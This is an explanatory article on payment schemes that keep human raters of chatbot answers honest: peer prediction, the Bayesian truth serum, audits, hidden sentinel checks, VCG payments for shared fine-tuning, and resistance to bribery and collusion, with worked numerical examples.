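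Because raters judge many answers, later schemes can score two raters by how often their reports on the same answer match, minus how often their reports on different answers match. In the example, honest raters match 62.5 percent of the time on the same answer and 54.5 percent on different answers, for a score of 8 points. Raters who always say "helpful" match 100 percent of the time on both and score zero. A rater who found an answer unhelpful also scores better by saying so. That report matches an honest partner's 46 percent of the time on the same answer and 35 percent on a different one, for a gain of 11 points, while saying "helpful" would lose 11. The developer doesn't need to know any of these probabilities in advance.

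Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) generalised this idea in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. They pay each rater according to the mutual information between the rater's reports and a partner's, which measures how much one set of reports helps to predict the other. A constant or random report predicts nothing. More generally, raters who distort what they observed can only preserve or reduce the mutual information.

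But raters can coordinate on something other than their honest opinions. Suppose they agree to call an answer helpful whenever it is longer than 200 words, and half of the answers are that long. Two raters' reports then always match when they rate the same answer, and match half the time when they rate different ones. They score 50 points instead of 8, and only need to check each answer's length.

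### The Bayesian truth serum

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each rater gives an opinion and predicts how many other raters will share it. The scheme pays more for opinions that turn out to be more common than raters predicted.

Suppose 30 percent of raters say they prefer a blunt answer to a polite one, but the geometric mean of raters' predictions for that share was 20 percent. Everyone who chose the blunt answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. If the geometric mean of the predictions for the polite answer was 80 percent, everyone who chose it scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

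The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who likes blunt answers will usually expect others to underestimate how common that taste is, and so expect to score best by reporting it. An honest rater can therefore profit from a minority opinion, which is unlikely under output agreement. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero.

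The developer doesn't have to know what raters believe in advance, but the theory requires a large number of raters who all started with the same beliefs. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists projects that apply the method to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. Using it for chatbot ratings would require many people to judge the same pair of answers and spend extra time on predictions.

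### Test questions and audits

Developers can avoid comparisons between raters by mixing in test questions with known answers. If the pass mark is nine out of ten, a rater who guesses between two options has a 1 percent chance of passing, while a careful rater who is right 90 percent of the time has a 74 percent chance. Lowering the pass mark to eight lets through 93 percent of the careful raters, but also 5 percent of the guessers.

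Test questions can check raters on facts and obvious mistakes, but not on taste. A rater who lies only about one political party can also answer all of them correctly.

In an audit, an expert judges some of the same items again. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied how much auditing a manager needs when some raters are reliable and the rest may say anything, possibly to cause harm. They proved that the number of items the manager must check to pick out nearly all the high-quality ones does not grow with the dataset. However, halving the share of low-quality items that slip through takes about four times as many checks. The result takes the manager's judgement as the standard of quality, which is reasonable for grading homework but less so for political answers.

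### When raters can copy a good AI

Checking raters' accuracy becomes less effective when an AI helps them. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider a rater who can check an AI's suggested label or submit it unchecked. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, checking changes the result at most 1 percent of the time, so a bonus for correct labels gives the rater little reason to check.

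Suppose catching a share $e$ of the AI's errors costs the worker $e^2/2$ dollars of effort per task. If the AI is wrong with probability $p$ and each correct label earns a bonus of $R$ dollars, the worker's best effort is $e = Rp$, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows what the developer has to pay to get workers to catch 80 percent of the errors.

| AI's error rate | Bonus per correct label | Expected pay per task |
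|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4 | $3.84 |
| 5% | $16 | $15.84 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 |

The effort itself costs the worker only 32 cents. Most of the payment rewards labels the AI would have got right anyway. Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse, and credit earlier work by Bastani and Cachon with identifying it for simple bonuses. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule that depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The result covers ordinary test questions. It also covers checks for agreement between workers, because two raters who copy the same AI will always agree.

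Their proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. If the developer could fine workers $80 for each wrong label, workers who made the same effort would pay an average of only 16 cents per task in fines when the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time. But few people would accept work on those terms.

Yin and colleagues instead propose hidden checks, which they call sentinel tasks. On a small random share of tasks, the developer shows the worker a wrong AI suggestion and pays a bonus for correcting it. With sentinels on 10 percent of tasks and a bonus of $8, the worker does best by choosing an effort level of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, however accurate the AI normally is. The expected bonus is 64 cents per task. The developer also has to pay to create the sentinels, which produce no new data because the developer already knows their answers.

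The checks work only if raters can't recognise them without doing the task. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past. Making such checks is harder when raters secretly consult their own chatbots, as some OpenAI contractors say their colleagues do. The developer doesn't control those chatbots, so it would have to find tasks that they get wrong.

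Yin and colleagues tested their method, which combines hidden checks with a rule for choosing which items to label, on two existing datasets. They estimated approval rates from a survey about messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election, and the relationship between two properties of proteins from a protein dataset. For the same precision, their method cost about 80 percent less than the alternatives on the survey and about 70 percent less on the protein data. The workers were simulated and chose their effort exactly as the theory predicts, so the savings show what the method could achieve if the theory is right about real workers.

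### Charging for influence

Sometimes the people who supply preferences are the developer's customers. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine several departments of a company, or several hospitals in a city, sharing the cost of one fine-tuned model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider trains the shared model to maximise the groups' total value, minus a penalty for differing from the starting model.

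Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group can gain by understating the value of its least favourite output, whatever the other groups report. This holds for any group that places some value on every output but likes some more than others. Their solution extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, a standard method from economics that charges each group for the loss it imposes on the others.

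Suppose three departments have to choose between a cautious model and a lively one, with values in thousands of dollars. For simplicity, this example leaves out the penalty.

| | Cautious model | Lively model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 60 | 0 |
| Sales | 0 | 40 |
| Support | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 50 |

The provider chooses the cautious model. Without Legal, the others would have got the lively model, worth 50 to them, so Legal pays 50. Sales and Support pay nothing because neither changed the result. If Sales claims that the lively model is worth 55 to it, the lively model wins by 65 to 60. Sales then pays 50 because the others get 10 instead of 60, but the model is worth only 40 to Sales.

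The general formula explains why honesty is always best. Let $W_{-i}(\theta)$ be the total value of model $\theta$ to everyone except group $i$, minus the penalty. If $\theta^*$ is the chosen model and $\theta_{-i}$ is the one the provider would have chosen without group $i$, the payment is

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\theta^*).$$

Group $i$ is left with its own value from $\theta^*$ minus its payment $p_i$. This equals everyone's total value from $\theta^*$ minus the penalty, less an amount that group $i$ can't affect. If group $i$ reports honestly, the provider maximises that total value minus the penalty, so honesty is best whatever the others report, unlike in peer prediction. For the common penalties, Sun and colleagues prove that any other payment that guarantees honesty can differ from $p_i$ only by an amount that doesn't depend on group $i$'s own report.

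The provider has to train an extra model for each group to find out what it would have chosen without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two approximations that need less computation. Using models saved partway through the main training requires no extra training, but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra training runs early keeps the guarantee, but the provider may have to pay some groups.

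The experiments used Llama-2 7B and two groups with different goals, such as harmlessness and humour. To save computation, the researchers trained a separate model for each goal and chose among blends of those models. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or by exaggerating how much its preferences differed from the other group's. With the payments, honesty gave the best result in every reported case. The groups were simulated, and the experiments covered only these two kinds of lie.

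This method suits a few organisations that have budgets and agree to pay for influence over a shared model. It doesn't suit hired raters, who expect to be paid. A project with 10,000 raters would also need 10,000 extra training runs. The method would be hard to justify for a public chatbot, because a group willing to pay more could buy more influence.

Even among a few organisations, the payments don't prevent collusion. If Sales and Support each claim that the lively model is worth 100 to them, it wins by 200 to 60. It would still have won by 100 to 60 if only one of them had taken part, so neither has to pay anything.

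### Pay against an outside stake

Payments for honesty have to compete with whatever a rater gains from lying. Suppose a sponsor offers a rater $g$ dollars for each false label. The developer audits a share $a$ of labels, an audit recognises a false label with probability $d$, and the rater then loses $F$ dollars. Lying pays if

$$g > a\,d\,F.$$

If the sponsor pays $1 per false label and the developer audits 5 percent of labels, the penalty has to exceed $20 even if the developer recognises every false label it audits. If it recognises only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $200.

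False opinions are hard to recognise because a sincere rater can also disagree with the auditor. Suppose the auditor agrees with 80 percent of honest labels and 20 percent of false ones, and the developer fines raters for every disagreement. Lying makes a fine only 60 percentage points more likely in an audit, so the fine has to exceed $33 to deter it. Honest raters would lose about 33 cents per label on average, a third of their pay if they earn $1 per label. Those with unusual opinions would lose more.

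Developers can't easily fine a rater $33, but they can stop offering work. If the job is worth $1,000 more to a rater than the next best option, a 5 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $50, far more than the sponsor's dollar. The threat is much weaker for a rater who plans to leave next week.

Miller and colleagues point out that peer prediction can also outweigh any conflict of interest up to a chosen size if the developer scales up the scores enough. In the example with helpful and unhelpful answers, offsetting a $1 bribe would require paying about $15.50 per point, and the best and worst payments for a single rating would then differ by about $14.

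A few cents for honesty might change the behaviour of a rater who acts from conviction rather than for a sponsor, since participants in the first ultimatum experiment gave up less than a cent on average by rejecting a low offer. But that experiment didn't test whether people would give up more, and some may care about a cause far more than about a few dollars.

Most of these schemes assume that raters have no stake in the result and only want to save effort. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, by Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, also allows for raters who collude to disrupt the system. Its payments are meant to keep the self-interested raters honest despite the disruption, not to make the disruptors honest.

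Raters who share a stake in the outcome can also confirm one another's lies. If honest raters choose a balanced answer over a partisan one 73 percent of the time, a group that always chooses the partisan answer can give it a majority by making up 32 percent of the raters on that topic. Paying raters for agreement then rewards the group and penalises honest raters who prefer the balanced answer.

The Bayesian truth serum can pay raters in a hidden campaign even more, because nobody else expects the campaign. Suppose everyone predicts that 10 percent of raters will choose a partisan answer. If 20 percent of the raters form a group that all choose it, and 10 percent of the others do too, the answer's share rises to 28 percent. Raters who chose it score ln(0.28/0.10) = 1.03, while those who chose the other answer score ln(0.72/0.90) = −0.22.

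*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) investigates when payments can resist collusion by some or all of the raters, using a computer to search for suitable schemes. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing partners at random after the ratings are in, so that colluders can't arrange to match a particular person. Random choice doesn't stop people who share a political view from all giving the same false answer without talking to each other. A developer could instead choose partners who are unlikely to share the rater's stake, for example by comparing doctors who consult for a drug company with doctors who don't, but it would first have to know what stakes its raters have.
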